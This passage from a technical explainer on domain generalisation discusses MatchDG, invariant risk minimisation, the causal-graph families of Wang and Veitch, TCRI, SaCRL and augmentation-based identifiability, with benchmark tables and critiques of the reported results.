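Most datasets do not record which inputs show the same object, and some may contain no two inputs that do. For example, the dogs in a collection of sketches may all be different from the dogs in a collection of photographs. Mahajan and colleagues developed MatchDG for these cases. It looks for inputs with *similar* causal features and works in two phases.

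The first phase learns which inputs to pair. It starts by pairing each input with a random input of the same class from another domain, then trains a network with a *contrastive loss*, which rewards it for making paired inputs more similar than inputs of different classes. For an input j and its partner k, the loss is

−log [ e^(s(j,k)/τ) / (e^(s(j,k)/τ) + Σᵢ e^(s(j,i)/τ)) ]

where s is the cosine similarity of two representations, a number between −1 and 1, and the sum runs over the inputs i in the batch that have a different class from j. The constant τ, set to 0.05, determines how much small differences in similarity matter. With a single input of another class, the loss is 0.69 if that input is as similar to j as the partner is. It falls to 0.13 if the partner's similarity is 0.9 and the other's is 0.8. Inputs of the same class as j that are not its partner do not appear in the formula,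 so the loss does not directly force all cows to look alike.

Every few passes through the data, MatchDG re-pairs each input with the same-class input from another domain whose representation is closest to its own. The slides illustrate this with four examples, which could be photographs: A shows a cow in France, B a different cow in Spain, C the same cow as A but in Spain, and D a camel in Spain. MatchDG might first pair A with B. Training then moves A's representation closer to B's and further from D's. If the representation now depends less on the differences between French and Spanish scenery, C may be closer to A than B is, in which case C becomes A's new partner.

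The second phase trains a network from scratch, using the PerfectMatch loss with the pairs from the first phase. Mahajan and colleagues separate the phases so that the classification loss does not interfere with the search for pairs. In their experiments, φ is the last layer of the network, so the penalty compares the class scores.

MatchDG assumes that two inputs of the same class are always closer in their causal features than two inputs of different classes. This is plausible for cows and camels, but less so for breeds of cattle, where two adults of different breeds may look more alike than an adult and a calf of the same breed. The two-dimensional counterexample also violates the assumption. An ill patient with a level of 0.1 in the second source domain is much closer to a healthy patient with a level of −0.1 in the first than to an ill patient with a level of 2.9. Mahajan and colleagues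 note that moving the classes further apart and increasing the offsets to compensate would satisfy the assumption, but x₁ would be just as misleading.

Even when the assumption holds, the closest input of the same class may not show the same or a similar object, because the assumption concerns distances between classes, while the search for partners depends on distances within a class.

A hybrid version, MDGHybrid, adds pairs known to be correct, each made up of a training image and an altered copy, for example one that has been flipped or had its colours changed. It applies a second penalty to differences between the two. Plain MatchDG also makes limited use of such copies, because its first phase stops training when the network is best at finding them in validation data.

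### Results on rotated images

The main tests used MNIST, which contains images of handwritten digits, and Fashion-MNIST, which contains images of clothing. Each training domain contained images rotated by one angle, and the target domain combined images at 0° and 90°, both outside the range of training angles. The true pairs were known because the domains contained rotated copies of the same images.

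| Dataset | Training angles | ERM | Random same-class pairs | MatchDG | True pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 15°, 30°, 45°, 60°, 75° | 93.0% | 93.4% | 95.1% | 96.0% |
| MNIST | 30°, 45°, 60° | 76.2% | 78.3% | 83.6% | 89.7% |
| MNIST | 30°, 45° | 59.7% | 63.8% | 69.7% | 80.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 15°, 30°, 45°, 60°, 75° | 77.9% | 77.0% | 80.9% | 81.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30°, 45°, 60° | 36.1% | 38.4% | 43.8% | 54.0% |
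| Fashion-MNIST | 30°, 45° | 26.1% | 26.9% | 33.0% | 41.8% |

MatchDG closed between 43% and 81% of the gap between ERM and training with true pairs. But even with true pairs, accuracy on clothing was only 41.8% when training used two angles. This is consistent with the possibility that a network can learn to undo particular rotations instead of ignoring rotation.

MatchDG did slightly worse than ERM on an easier version of the test, from Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's benchmark, DomainBed. This version uses six angles from 0° to 75° and holds out one at a time, so most targets lie between two training angles. With the benchmark's own small network and all 70,000 digits, Mahajan and colleagues report 97.6% for MatchDG and 98.0% for ERM. They suggest that a more powerful network would find better pairs.

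With five training angles, 28.9% of the pairs that MatchDG chose for MNIST were true pairs, compared with 15.8% for pairs chosen with an ERM network's representation. On Fashion-MNIST the figures were 17.9% and 2.1%. With MatchDG, the true partner was among the ten closest candidates for 64.2% of digits and 43.1% of clothing images. The paper's abstract puts this share at over 50% on both datasets, which is too high for the main clothing experiment, with 10,000 images per domain. With 2,000 clothing images per domain, the share was 71.2%. When the pairs were not updated during training, only 12.3% of the digit pairs and 7.7% of the clothing pairs were correct.

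Another experiment fixed the share of true pairs in advance and chose the rest at random within each class.

| Share of true pairs | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| None fixed | 93.4% | 77.0% |
| 25% | 93.8% | 77.8% |
| 50% | 94.0% | 78.0% |
| 75% | 94.7% | 78.9% |
| 100% | 96.0% | 81.6% |

Accuracy rises with the share of true pairs, as the theory predicts. But MatchDG scored 95.1% and 80.9% with far fewer true pairs than the 75% row. Its incorrect pairs must have been more useful than random ones, presumably because they joined digits in similar handwriting or clothes of similar cut. Much of the benefit apparently doesn't require exact matches.

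Matching has a practical advantage over methods that compare losses between domains, such as invariant risk minimisation. Once a network classifies all its training examples correctly, its losses are close to zero in every domain, so they barely differ and the penalty has little effect. Mahajan and colleagues found that the matching penalty stayed well above zero in a network trained with ERM, even after its training error reached zero.

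### Results on drawings and X-rays

The gains were smaller on PACS, the benchmark of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. The table gives the average accuracy over the four held-out styles for three networks, from the oldest to the most powerful. RSC is a rival method designed to reduce a network's reliance on its most prominent features.

| Network | ERM | Random same-class pairs | MatchDG | Hybrid | RSC |
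|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 68.9% | 69.7% | 69.9% | 70.5% | 76.1% |
| ResNet-18 | 81.7% | 81.9% | 83.2% | 84.4% | 85.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 85.7% | 85.5% | 86.1% | 87.5% | 87.8% |

RSC was ahead in every row, although Mahajan and colleagues could not tell whether its developers had used target data to choose their settings. When Mahajan and colleagues used target data to choose the hybrid's settings with ResNet-18, its accuracy rose to 85.5%.

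"Domain Generalization using Causal Matching" presents the PACS results as evidence that choosing the right invariance matters, but the ResNet-50 comparison gives this little support. CORAL, which aims at domain invariance, scored 86.0%, almost the same as MatchDG. Class-conditional DANN scored 82.8%, below the 84.6% of ordinary DANN, although the graph suggests that the class-conditional version should be better. Differences in how the methods are implemented seem to matter at least as much as differences in the invariance conditions they enforce.

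The hardest test was to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from three sources (NIH, CheXpert and RSNA). Mahajan and colleagues added a misleading cue by shifting down the training images of patients without pneumonia, but left the target images unshifted.

| Target | ERM | Random same-class pairs | MatchDG | Hybrid | CSD | Trained on the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSNA | 55.1% | 56.3% | 58.2% | 64.3% | 58.6% | 73.8% |
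| CheXpert | 60.9% | 55.3% | 59.0% | 60.6% | 64.4% | 66.5% |
| NIH | 53.4% | 53.1% | 53.2% | 57.6% | 54.7% | 59.9% |

CSD tries to split a classifier into a part common to all domains and a part specific to each. The classes were balanced, so guessing would score 50%.

The hybrid gained 9.2 points over ERM on RSNA and 4.2 on NIH, but nothing on CheXpert. MatchDG without the altered copies helped only on RSNA, and random pairs clearly hurt performance on CheXpert. Mahajan and colleagues suggest that the variety of images within the source domains may be responsible. MatchDG's assumption is also doubtful here, because the lungs of a healthy child and a healthy adult may differ more than those of a healthy adult and an adult with mild pneumonia.

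The hybrid may have succeeded partly because of the alterations used. The misleading cue was the position of the lungs, and the alterations included random crops, which move the lungs within the frame. Pairing an image with a shifted copy of itself trains the network to ignore this cue. The gain might be smaller for a cue that the alterations leave unchanged, such as scanner contrast.

### Later tests of MatchDG

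In a follow-up study, *The Connection between Out-of-Distribution Generalization and Privacy of ML Models*, Mahajan, Tople and Sharma (2021) asked whether higher target accuracy means that a network has learned the causal features. They compared several methods on the rotated images. For each image, they ranked the others by the similarity of their representations and recorded the rank of its true partner. Training with true pairs gave the best ranks and the highest target accuracy. Training with random same-class pairs gave higher accuracy than ERM or invariant risk minimisation, but worse ranks than either.

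A method can generalise better without coming closer to object invariance. One possible reason is that matching random pairs within a class pushes all its members towards the same representation, which can improve classification while erasing the differences between objects. Mahajan and colleagues found that none of the methods designed to learn causal features learned them fully. They could not repeat the measurement on the chest X-rays because nobody knows which images from different hospitals should match.

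It is also hard to decide when to stop training. *Diversity Boosted Learning for Domain Generalization with Large Number of Domains* (2022) reports about 20 runs of MatchDG on each of the two rotated datasets. Accuracy in the target domain peaked and then fell, while accuracy on validation data from the source domains kept rising. A developer who stops at the best validation score will therefore stop too late, and cannot see the peak directly without target data. Two alternatives to random sampling for choosing the training data raised the final accuracy and brought it closer to the peak.

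Choosing settings with target data also affects comparisons with later methods. *Moderately Distributional Exploration for Domain Generalization* (2023) lists MatchDG at 84.6% on PACS with ResNet-18. This matches the result Mahajan and colleagues got when they chose settings with target data; without it, they got 83.2%. The 1.4-point difference is almost as large as MatchDG's advantage over ERM.

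*Feature Matching Intervention* (2025) proposes a successor that needs only one source domain and no search for similar objects. It uses part of the network to extract spurious features, then matches training examples by how those features classify them. This avoids MatchDG's assumption about distances between classes, but the method depends on that part of the network extracting the background and not the animal.

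## When the causal arrows run differently

The standard graph has an arrow from the causal factor X_c to the class Y, but in some tasks the arrow should run from Y to X_c. For example, an eye disease damages blood vessels, and the damage shows up in a photograph, so the class is a cause of the image. Reversing the arrow changes which distributions stay the same in a new domain, and therefore which invariance condition a method should impose.

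### Hidden causes of the input

*The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning* (Wang and Veitch, 2022) starts with a system that screens photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes. Beede and colleagues had studied this system at 11 clinics in Thailand and found large differences in performance. Possible reasons included room lighting, worn cameras and inconsistent use of eye drops.

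Wang and Veitch represent such influences by a hidden variable Z, which affects the input X but not the class Y. Z is nevertheless correlated with Y. For example, staff may be more likely to leave the light on for patients with poor eyesight. Z therefore plays the part of the domain factor X_n. The correlation comes from a second hidden variable, U, which is a common cause of Z and Y. Only the distribution of U changes between domains:

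Pᵈ(X, Y) = Σ_u Pᵈ(U = u) · P(X, Y given U = u)

The next step is to define the part of the photograph that Z does not affect. Let X(z) be the photograph that would have resulted if Z had been z. A function g is *counterfactually invariant* if

g(X(z)) = g(X(z′)) for all values z and z′

The number of broken blood vessels is such a function, but the average brightness is not. Wang and Veitch define the *invariant part* of X, or X⊥, as the information available to all such functions. The definition compares the same eye under different lighting, so it is closer to the object invariance of Mahajan and colleagues than to a comparison of distributions. A clinic usually takes only one of the possible photographs, so ordinary data cannot show directly whether a function is counterfactually invariant.

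The arrows between U, X⊥ and Y can still differ. Wang and Veitch prove that under their assumptions every graph belongs to one of three families. If Y causes X⊥, the task is *anti-causal*. If X⊥ causes Y, U must influence Y either directly or through X⊥. It cannot do both, because U would then confound the relationship between X⊥ and Y and make it change between domains.

| Family | Main arrows | Example | Condition that X⊥ satisfies | Is the best predictor from X⊥ the same in every domain? |
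|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-causal | U → Y → X⊥ | Retinal photographs | X⊥ is independent of D given Y | Only if class proportions stay the same |
| Confounded outcome | U → Y ← X⊥ | Product reviews | X⊥ is independent of D | Not in general |
| Confounded descendant | U → X⊥ → Y | Medical tests | Y is independent of D given X⊥ | Yes |

The condition is class-conditional invariance for anti-causal tasks and domain invariance for confounded outcomes, both described in the previous section. Wang and Veitch call the condition for confounded descendants *sufficiency invariance*.

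### Photographs, reviews and medical tests

In the retinal example, U can influence the damaged vessels only by influencing who has the disease. Conditioning on Y blocks this path, so damage is equally common among ill patients in every clinic. A classifier that uses only X⊥ therefore has the same error rates within each class everywhere. If it misses 10% of ill patients and wrongly flags 5% of healthy ones, its overall error rate is 6% in a clinic where a fifth of the patients are ill and 7.5% where half are. A different threshold might do better in the second clinic, but the loss from keeping the old one is small unless the class proportions change a lot. Wang and Veitch believe these proportions usually change little in practice.

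In the product example, the task is to predict from the text of a review whether any reader voted it helpful. Z is how upbeat the writer is, and each type of product is a domain. Books may attract more upbeat people than electronics, and upbeat readers may be quicker to vote a review helpful. U, the temperament of the people a product attracts, then affects both the tone of the reviews and the votes. U does not affect the parts of the text unrelated to tone, so X⊥ has the same distribution for books and electronics.

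This does not guarantee accurate predictions. A book review might have an 80% chance of a helpful vote, while an equally informative camera review has a 40% chance. No single predictor that uses only X⊥ can give both probabilities. Wang and Veitch note an exception from earlier work by Veitch and colleagues, in which the effects of U and the text add together.

In the medical example, the task is to predict a disease from many tests. Some tests reflect causes of the disease and others reflect its effects, and the patients' demographics may be linked to both in ways that differ between hospitals. X⊥ consists of the direct causes of the disease. Since P(Y given X⊥) is the same in every hospital, the best predictor based on X⊥ alone in one hospital is also the best in the others.

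The harvest model has the same structure, with fertility as X⊥ and the scale reading as an effect. The standard graph also belongs to this family if we treat X_c as part of the input.

Wang and Veitch state that every counterfactually invariant representation satisfies the condition for its family. This claim is too strong for confounded descendants. A representation that gives every patient the same value is counterfactually invariant but contains no information about Y, so Y still depends on the domain if the disease is more common in some hospitals. The condition does hold for the whole of X⊥, and for any representation that keeps all the information in X⊥ about Y.

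The three conditions are weaker than counterfactual invariance, so a representation can satisfy the right one and still depend on Z. But a learner can measure and enforce them with ordinary data. However, a condition from the wrong family can exclude X⊥, and Wang and Veitch warn that enforcing it may make a predictor depend more on Z.

### The dispute over class-conditional invariance

Wang and Veitch recommend class-conditional invariance for anti-causal tasks, whereas Mahajan and colleagues reject it. They disagree because their graphs differ. In Wang and Veitch's anti-causal graphs, the domain can change how many patients are ill, but not what the disease looks like among those who are. Mahajan and colleagues allow the domain to be correlated with the object even within a class, so one clinic may see more advanced cases than another.

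A feature that measures the damage perfectly would then violate class-conditional invariance, just as the cows' shape did in the previous section when one place had more calves. To represent this case, we would need arrows from U to both the damage and the disease. Wang and Veitch exclude that combination, so the case lies outside all three of their families.

The two papers agree when P(X_c given Y) is the same in every domain, because Mahajan and colleagues prove that class-conditional invariance works under that assumption. More detailed labels can sometimes make the assumption true. If doctors record the stage of the disease and not just its presence, patients with the same label have more similar eyes, and differences in the mix of stages between clinics matter less. Object invariance is the extreme case, in which each patient is treated as a separate class.

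The papers also agree in not recommending class-conditional invariance when annotators assign the labels. In the graph of Mahajan and colleagues, X_c determines the recorded label and can itself vary with the domain. This graph is closest to Wang and Veitch's confounded-descendant family, for which they do not recommend class-conditional invariance.

To support their advice, Wang and Veitch cite experiments by Tachet des Combes and colleagues in which class-conditional methods consistently beat methods that enforce domain invariance. They attribute this to the anti-causal structure of the benchmarks. But class-conditional methods have an advantage whenever class proportions differ between domains, whichever way the causal arrows run. And on PACS, class-conditional DANN did worse than ordinary DANN (see the previous section).

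### Invariant risk minimisation

*Invariant risk minimisation* (IRM), the method of Arjovsky and colleagues, looks for a representation φ for which a single classifier w is the best possible in every source domain. Writing R_d for the expected loss in domain d, it solves

minimise Σ_d R_d(w ∘ φ) over φ and w

subject to: for every source domain d, no other classifier v makes R_d(v ∘ φ) smaller than R_d(w ∘ φ)

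With squared error or cross-entropy, the best classifier predicts the mean of Y given the representation φ(X). The constraint therefore requires this mean to be the same in all source domains at every value of φ(X) they share, which is sufficiency invariance when there are two classes.

In the harvest model, fertility satisfies the constraint because its best coefficient is the same in both domains, while the scale's reading fails it because its best coefficient is slightly below 0.96 in one domain and above it in the other. IRM, unlike the invariant causal prediction of Peters and colleagues, accepts fertility even if the noise in the harvest changes between domains, because the noise affects the spread of the harvest but not its mean.

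The constraint is hard to enforce because it contains a separate optimisation for each domain. Arjovsky and colleagues replace it with a penalty. They multiply the network's output f by a number w, fixed at 1, and measure how quickly the loss in each domain would change if w moved:

Σ_d [ R_d(f) + λ · (slope of R_d(w · f) with respect to w, at w = 1)² ]

A slope of zero means that scaling all the predictions slightly up or down would not reduce the error in that domain. With squared error, the slope is 2(E[f²] − E[fY]). If f is the fertility, both terms equal σ² and the slope is zero in each domain. If f is 0.96 times the scale's reading, the slope is about +0.31 when σ² is 10 and −1.23 when it is 20. The predictions are slightly too large in the first domain and too small in the second, so the penalty is positive.

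Arjovsky and colleagues justify IRM by considering every domain that interventions could produce without changing the mean of Y given its direct causes. A predictor is invariant across all these domains only if it uses exactly those direct causes, and such a predictor also has the lowest worst-case loss. But invariance across the source domains need not extend to the rest. For linear models, their theorem requires more than

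k − r + k/r

sufficiently varied source domains, where k is the number of inputs and r is the number of independent features in the representation. With 100 inputs and 10 features, that is more than 100 domains. They found that two domains were often enough in practice, but they could not prove a similar theorem for nonlinear networks.

The argument about direct causes applies to the confounded-descendant family. In an anti-causal task, IRM can reject a good feature if class proportions vary between domains. For example, the scan shadow described in the first section indicates a 4/5 probability of illness in a hospital where half the patients are ill, but only 1/2 in one where a fifth are. So no single classifier based on the shadow is best in both hospitals.

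Wang and Veitch correct for this by weighting each example by P₀(y) / Pᵈ(y), where P₀ is a fixed set of class proportions. To make the classes equal in the hospital where a fifth of patients are ill, each ill patient counts 2.5 times and each healthy one 0.625 times. After reweighting, the probability of illness given the shadow is 4/5 in both hospitals. They prove that, in anti-causal tasks, every representation with class-conditional invariance satisfies this reweighted version of IRM's constraint.

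### Colored MNIST

Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRM on Colored MNIST, which they made from images of handwritten digits in three steps:

1. Give digits 0 to 4 one label and digits 5 to 9 the other.
2. Reverse the label in 25% of the images.
3. Colour the image red or green according to its label, but use the wrong colour in 20% of images in one source domain, 10% in the other and 90% in the target.

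These probabilities are the same as in the worked example with cows and camels, with the digit replacing the animal's shape and the colour replacing the background. ERM scored 87.4% in the source domains and 17.1% in the target. IRM scored 70.8% in the source domains and 66.9% in the target, not far below the 73.0% that ERM reached in the target when trained on grey images.

Researchers disagree about which graph describes this dataset. When the dataset is generated, the digit determines the label and the label determines the colour. *Causally Inspired Regularization Enables Domain General Representations* (Salaudeen and Koyejo, 2024) therefore treats it as causal. Wang and Veitch call it anti-causal and simulate a simplified version in which the label comes first and determines both shape and colour.

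Both descriptions fit the data because the classes are about equally common. Choosing the label by a fair coin flip and then a shape that agrees with it 75% of the time gives the same joint distribution as choosing the shape first and then the label, with the same probabilities. Arjovsky and colleagues note that class-conditional matching could in principle solve Colored MNIST as well as IRM does, because the mix of digits and labels is the same in every domain. The benchmark therefore cannot show which condition is right.

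Wang and Veitch separated the two graphs by making the classes unequal. They used one binary variable for shape and another for colour, with four source domains. In the anti-causal version, they chose the label first, with 10%, 90%, 30% and 70% of labels positive in the four domains. In the confounded-descendant version, they varied the shape this way instead and derived the label from it. In both versions, the shape agreed with the label 75% of the time, and the colour was misleading in the target domain.

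The table shows the scores each method learned, as log-odds of the positive label. A predictor that used only shape, and used it correctly, would give +1.10 or −1.10.

| Shape | Colour | Anti-causal: IRM | Anti-causal: reweighted IRM | Confounded descendant: IRM | Confounded descendant: reweighted IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| + | + | 2.53 | 1.16 | 1.1 | 0 |
| + | − | −0.93 | 1.08 | 1.1 | 0 |
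| − | + | −0.08 | −1.11 | −1.1 | 0 |
| − | − | −3.19 | −1.03 | −1.1 | 0 |

Ordinary IRM and the reweighted version each succeed on one graph and fail on the other. In the anti-causal data, an example with a positive shape has a 25% probability of having the positive label in the domain where that label is rarest, but 96% where it is most common. Ordinary IRM cannot treat this relationship as stable, and it learns a predictor that relies heavily on colour. With the sign of each score as the prediction, ordinary IRM is 42.5% accurate in the target domain, compared with 75% for the reweighted version.

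In the confounded-descendant data, the relationship between shape and label is stable until reweighting equalises the classes. Shape and label then agree 61% of the time in two of the source domains and 72% in the other two. Reweighted IRM has no stable relationship to use, so it gives every example a score of zero.

This matters because Wang and Veitch report that people who use IRM routinely balance the classes when preparing data, often without documenting it. A developer who balances them may switch from one causal assumption to another without realising it. However, the experiment is very simple, and Wang and Veitch avoided certain settings in which Kamath and colleagues had shown that IRM's penalty fails for other reasons.

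### A condition that two graphs share

Salaudeen and Koyejo avoid choosing between the causal and anti-causal graphs by using a property of both, which is that the causal and spurious features are independent given the class within any one domain. In their causal graph, the causal features determine the class, which then influences the spurious features. For example, vaccination rates affect the spread of a disease, and the disease causes coughing. In their anti-causal graph, the class influences both kinds of feature. This graph also assumes that class proportions are the same in every domain, which rules out the problem that Wang and Veitch identified in IRM.

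Salaudeen and Koyejo add a third graph, in which the spurious features depend on the causal ones and give no further information about the class. For instance, the severity of an illness may determine both how long a patient stays in hospital and whether the patient has to return. They consider ERM sufficient in this case, citing Ahuja and colleagues. But that result holds only under certain conditions on the source domains, such as that they contain every combination of causal and spurious features found in the target.

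Their method, *target conditioned representation independence* (TCRI), trains two representations. One classifier, shared by all source domains, uses only the representation meant to be causal. Each domain also has its own classifier that uses both representations, which encourages the two together to retain all the useful information. A penalty discourages dependence between the two representations within a class. At test time, only the shared classifier makes predictions.

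Salaudeen and Koyejo (2022), in *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations*, wanted a condition beyond IRM's because a representation can satisfy IRM's constraint in the source domains while leaving out some of the causes. For example, if all the source regions have the same public health policy, a predictor might use vaccination rates and ignore the policy. It would then fail in a region with a different policy.

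TCRI's condition has its own weakness in that it is symmetric. On Colored MNIST, the condition holds if one representation contains the digit and the other the colour, but it also holds if they are swapped. When the colour is 90% and 80% accurate in the source domains, the shared classifier's loss is lower after the swap. The 2022 version of TCRI also includes IRM's penalty, which could distinguish the two assignments because the reliability of colour differs between domains, but the 2024 version omits it.

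Salaudeen and Koyejo tested the 2024 version by holding out each of the three Colored MNIST domains in turn. Its worst-domain accuracy was 45.1%, compared with 10.0% for ERM. When they used target data to choose the settings, it rose to 65.7%. With the reversed colours as the target, the shared classifier scored 66% and 63% in the source domains but 44% in the target. A classifier that ignored colour would have scored about the same in all three domains.

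In another test, they rearranged the PACS pictures so that drawing style was linked to the class, and reversed the link between two of the three domains. TCRI's worst-domain accuracy was 62.3%, compared with 31.2% for ERM and 37.7% for the next-best method.

### Inferring the graph from data

Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, try to learn the graph and the representation together. Their method, SaCRL, measures how far the current representation violates each of the three conditions of Wang and Veitch. It converts the violations V₁, V₂ and V₃ into weights:

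weight of graph k = e^(−βV_k) / Σⱼ e^(−βVⱼ)

With β = 50, violations of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.05 give weights of about 67%, 24% and 9%. Training reduces the prediction loss together with a penalty dominated by the smallest violation, and β increases during training. At the end, the method selects the graph whose condition is violated least.

The method assumes that a representation can satisfy the right condition and still predict well, but must lose useful information to satisfy a wrong one. This assumption fails if the causal features determine the class without error, because a representation consisting only of the correct label then satisfies both class-conditional and sufficiency invariance. Colored MNIST is also a difficult case because, with the same mix of digits in every domain, a representation of the digit alone satisfies all three conditions. Colour alone satisfies domain invariance,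 because half the images are red in every domain.

On Colored MNIST, Behnam and Wang report that SaCRL selected the anti-causal graph, which they consider the right one, in 92% of runs. They also say their results come from five runs, which cannot produce that percentage. The selection is also weak evidence of causal discovery, because the causal and anti-causal graphs both fit the data.

| Method | Accuracy in the target |
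|---|---|
| SaCRL | 45.2% |
| ERM | 27.2% |
| VREx | 24.3% |
| IRM | 21.3% |
| CIRCE | 10.3% |

VREx penalises differences in loss between domains, and CIRCE is designed to enforce class-conditional invariance. SaCRL's 45.2% is 18 points above ERM, but below the 50% expected from guessing between two classes and far below the 66.9% that Arjovsky and colleagues reported for IRM on their version of the task. CIRCE did worst, even though it targets the condition for the graph that Behnam and Wang consider correct. They attribute this to a penalty too weak to overcome the colour cue within their training budget.

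The comparison probably also favours SaCRL, because Behnam and Wang used accuracy in the target domain to choose the strength of its penalty. They trained on two source domains, although their tests on synthetic data suggest that the method needs at least three. In those tests, it identified the right graph 71.5% of the time with two domains and 89% with three.

SaCRL identifies the causal graph better in data designed to have a known one. With 5,000 synthetic examples, it was right at least 95% of the time for each of the three graphs. With 500, it identified the anti-causal graph only 68% of the time. On five datasets simulated from published causal networks, it was right in 75% to 95% of runs, though none of these datasets was anti-causal.

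The results on PACS are harder to interpret. SaCRL selected the confounded-descendant graph when the target was photographs or cartoons, and the anti-causal graph when it was paintings or sketches. Leaving out one style should not reverse the causal direction between the pictures and their labels in the remaining styles, though Behnam and Wang take the change as a sign that the method responds to the data. Their statistical test also rejected an exact fit for the selected graph in all four cases, and they describe each selection as only the closest of the three graphs.

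A further experiment suggests that SaCRL's benefits do not depend on finding the right graph. Behnam and Wang simulated data in which X and Y influence each other, so none of the three graphs was correct. SaCRL assigned weights of about 42% each to the anti-causal and confounded-descendant graphs, and scored 73.9% in the target domain, compared with 61.2% for ERM.

### Choosing a graph in practice

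A practitioner can start by asking where the labels came from. Arjovsky and colleagues present two views as a dialogue between students. One argues that most image classification is causal, because people look at the pixels and then write down a label. The other cites Schölkopf's view that recognising handwritten digits is anti-causal, because the writer has a digit in mind before drawing it. A medical dataset can contain both kinds of label. A radiologist's reading of an X-ray is an effect of the image, but a biopsy result is not. The same X-rays may therefore need different conditions depending on which label a developer uses.

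If annotators label images consistently and the image shows everything they need, P(Y given X) is stable and the choice matters less. The students in the dialogue suggest that this is why ERM does so well at predicting human annotations, although it can still fail when data are scarce or the target contains unfamiliar images.

The source domains can provide some evidence if their class proportions differ. Under class-conditional invariance, a classifier should have the same error rate among ill patients in every hospital, and likewise among healthy ones. Under sufficiency invariance, patients with the same score should be equally likely to be ill in every hospital. An imperfect classifier generally cannot meet both requirements. Suppose it flags 90% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones everywhere. In a hospital where half of all patients are ill, 90% of those it flags will be ill, but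 where only a fifth are ill, the figure falls to 69%.

A developer can check which of these quantities varies less across the source hospitals. The result is only a clue, because the classifier may be using the lighting as well as the disease, and both quantities may vary if one hospital sees more advanced cases. If the class proportions are equal, as in Colored MNIST, the check may not distinguish the graphs.

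One dataset can also contain several causal structures. In Behnam and Wang's example of hospital records, a disease causes symptoms, biomarkers share a genetic cause with the diagnosis, and vital signs respond to both the disease and its unrecorded severity. A single condition on the whole representation would then be wrong for some variables. Behnam and Wang describe a version of SaCRL that selects a graph for each variable separately, but this version requires more data.

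The choice of graph also affects methods that adjust for the spurious feature directly. *Revisiting Spurious Correlation in Domain Generalization* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2024) considers two explanations for the correlation between colour and label in Colored MNIST. Colour and label may share a hidden common cause, or the analysis may condition on a common effect of both, the learned representation. In the paper's common-effect graph, adjusting for colour removes a bias in the estimated effect of the digit on the label. In its common-cause graph, that estimate is already unbiased, and adjusting for colour biases it by opening a new path.

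Qin and colleagues favour the common-effect graph because ERM fails when the training colours are biased, which they think should not happen if the digit's effect is unconfounded. But this failure does not show which graph is right, because ERM uses any cue that improves its predictions, whether or not the causal feature's effect is confounded, as the worked example with cows and camels showed.

Their method adjusts for colour by giving each image a weight of one divided by the probability of its digit given its colour. If 90% of red images show a 0 and 10% show a 1, each red 0 gets a weight of about 1.1 and each red 1 a weight of 10. The two digits then count equally among the red images, so colour no longer predicts the digit.

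If a developer can't determine the graph from the origin of the labels or from the data, they can alter the training images instead. Wang and Veitch prove that this works for all three families if the alterations cover every value of Z and leave X⊥ unchanged.

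## Separating the factors by changing the background

Altering the background of training images helps a learner separate the causal factor X_c from the domain factor X_n. If two pictures show the same cow on different ground, the difference between them cannot be what makes the animal a cow. A collection of ordinary photographs, even one from many countries, does not show which parts of a picture belong to which factor.

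### Why ordinary data leave X_c open

To prove that X_c is not identifiable, even when an experimenter can set the domain, Mahajan and colleagues use a version of their model in which the object o, the domain d, the label y and the input x are all single numbers:

y = o

x = o + o · d

The causal factor could be the object itself, so x_c = o. The label then equals x_c, and the input equals x_c + o · d. The causal factor could also be x_c = o³, in which case the label is the cube root of x_c, and the input is that cube root plus o · d. Either way, an object with o = 2 has the label 2, and its input is 8 in a domain with d = 3 and 12 in a domain with d = 5. The data are the same for both choices, whether the experimenter sets d or only observes it.

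This ambiguity is harmless by itself, because o can be calculated from o³ and a classifier could use either. But the graph also allows ambiguities that can cause errors. Suppose each object is an animal with a species and a coat colour, and the label depends only on the species. X_c could be the species alone, with coat colour and the ground both treated as domain-dependent, or it could be species and colour together, with only the ground domain-dependent. Both versions produce the same photographs and labels in every country. But only the second lets a causal-invariant classifier use colour, and that classifier could misclassify white camels in a new country if all the camels in training were brown.

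Mahajan and colleagues treat the arrow from the object to the domain-dependent features as optional, but the coat colour example relies on it. Without that arrow, every visible property of the animal must belong to X_c. Because they cannot recover X_c, Mahajan and colleagues aim for any representation that stays the same across pictures of one object.

### What pairs of pictures can determine

Pairs of inputs that share X_c and differ in X_n can show whether coat colour belongs to X_c or X_n, using knowledge supplied by whoever made the pairs. If some pairs show the same animal with its coat recoloured, and the developer declares that both pictures have the same class, then colour belongs to X_n.

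Von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, work out what a network can learn from such pairs without any labels. In their model, an image is x = f(c, s), where c is the content, s is the style, and f is a smooth function that can be inverted. *Data augmentation*, the practice of adding altered copies of training images, produces a second view

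x̃ = f(c, s̃)

in which the content is the same but a random selection of the style variables has changed. Only some need to change each time. For example, distorting the colours leaves positions alone, and flipping the image leaves the colours alone.

Their main result is that training on these pairs can identify the content up to an invertible mapping, meaning that the learned representation contains all the information in c and none that belongs only to s. They prove versions of this for models that generate images and for networks that only encode them. For ordinary encoders, the training objective rewards similar representations for the two views, which discourages the network from keeping the style. It also rewards spreading representations out over different images, which prevents the network from giving every image the same representation. Contrastive losses, which pull matched images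 together and push others apart, approximately combine these two rewards.

Other identifiability results use several domains instead of pairs. The paper cites a proof that the hidden factors of a general nonlinear model cannot be recovered from a single dataset without further assumptions, and later results showing that a domain label or a time stamp can make recovery possible. Those later results can recover individual factors, such as an object's size and position, whereas pairs recover the content only as a block, but they require the factors to be independent once the domain is known. This condition rules out a country in which camels prefer sand, so the results do not conflict with the negative result of Mahajan and colleagues, whose graph allows such a link. Von Kügelgen and colleagues do not require independence and let the content influence the style, though not the reverse.

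Their "content" is whatever the alterations leave unchanged, which need not be X_c. A meadow is still recognisable after flips, crops and changes of colour, so it counts as content, and a classifier trained on the representation can still use it. To isolate the animal, some of the pairs must change the background. f must also be invertible, so each image must determine its content and style exactly. This excludes the silhouettes at dusk that could be cows or camels.

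### Augmentation as a simulated intervention

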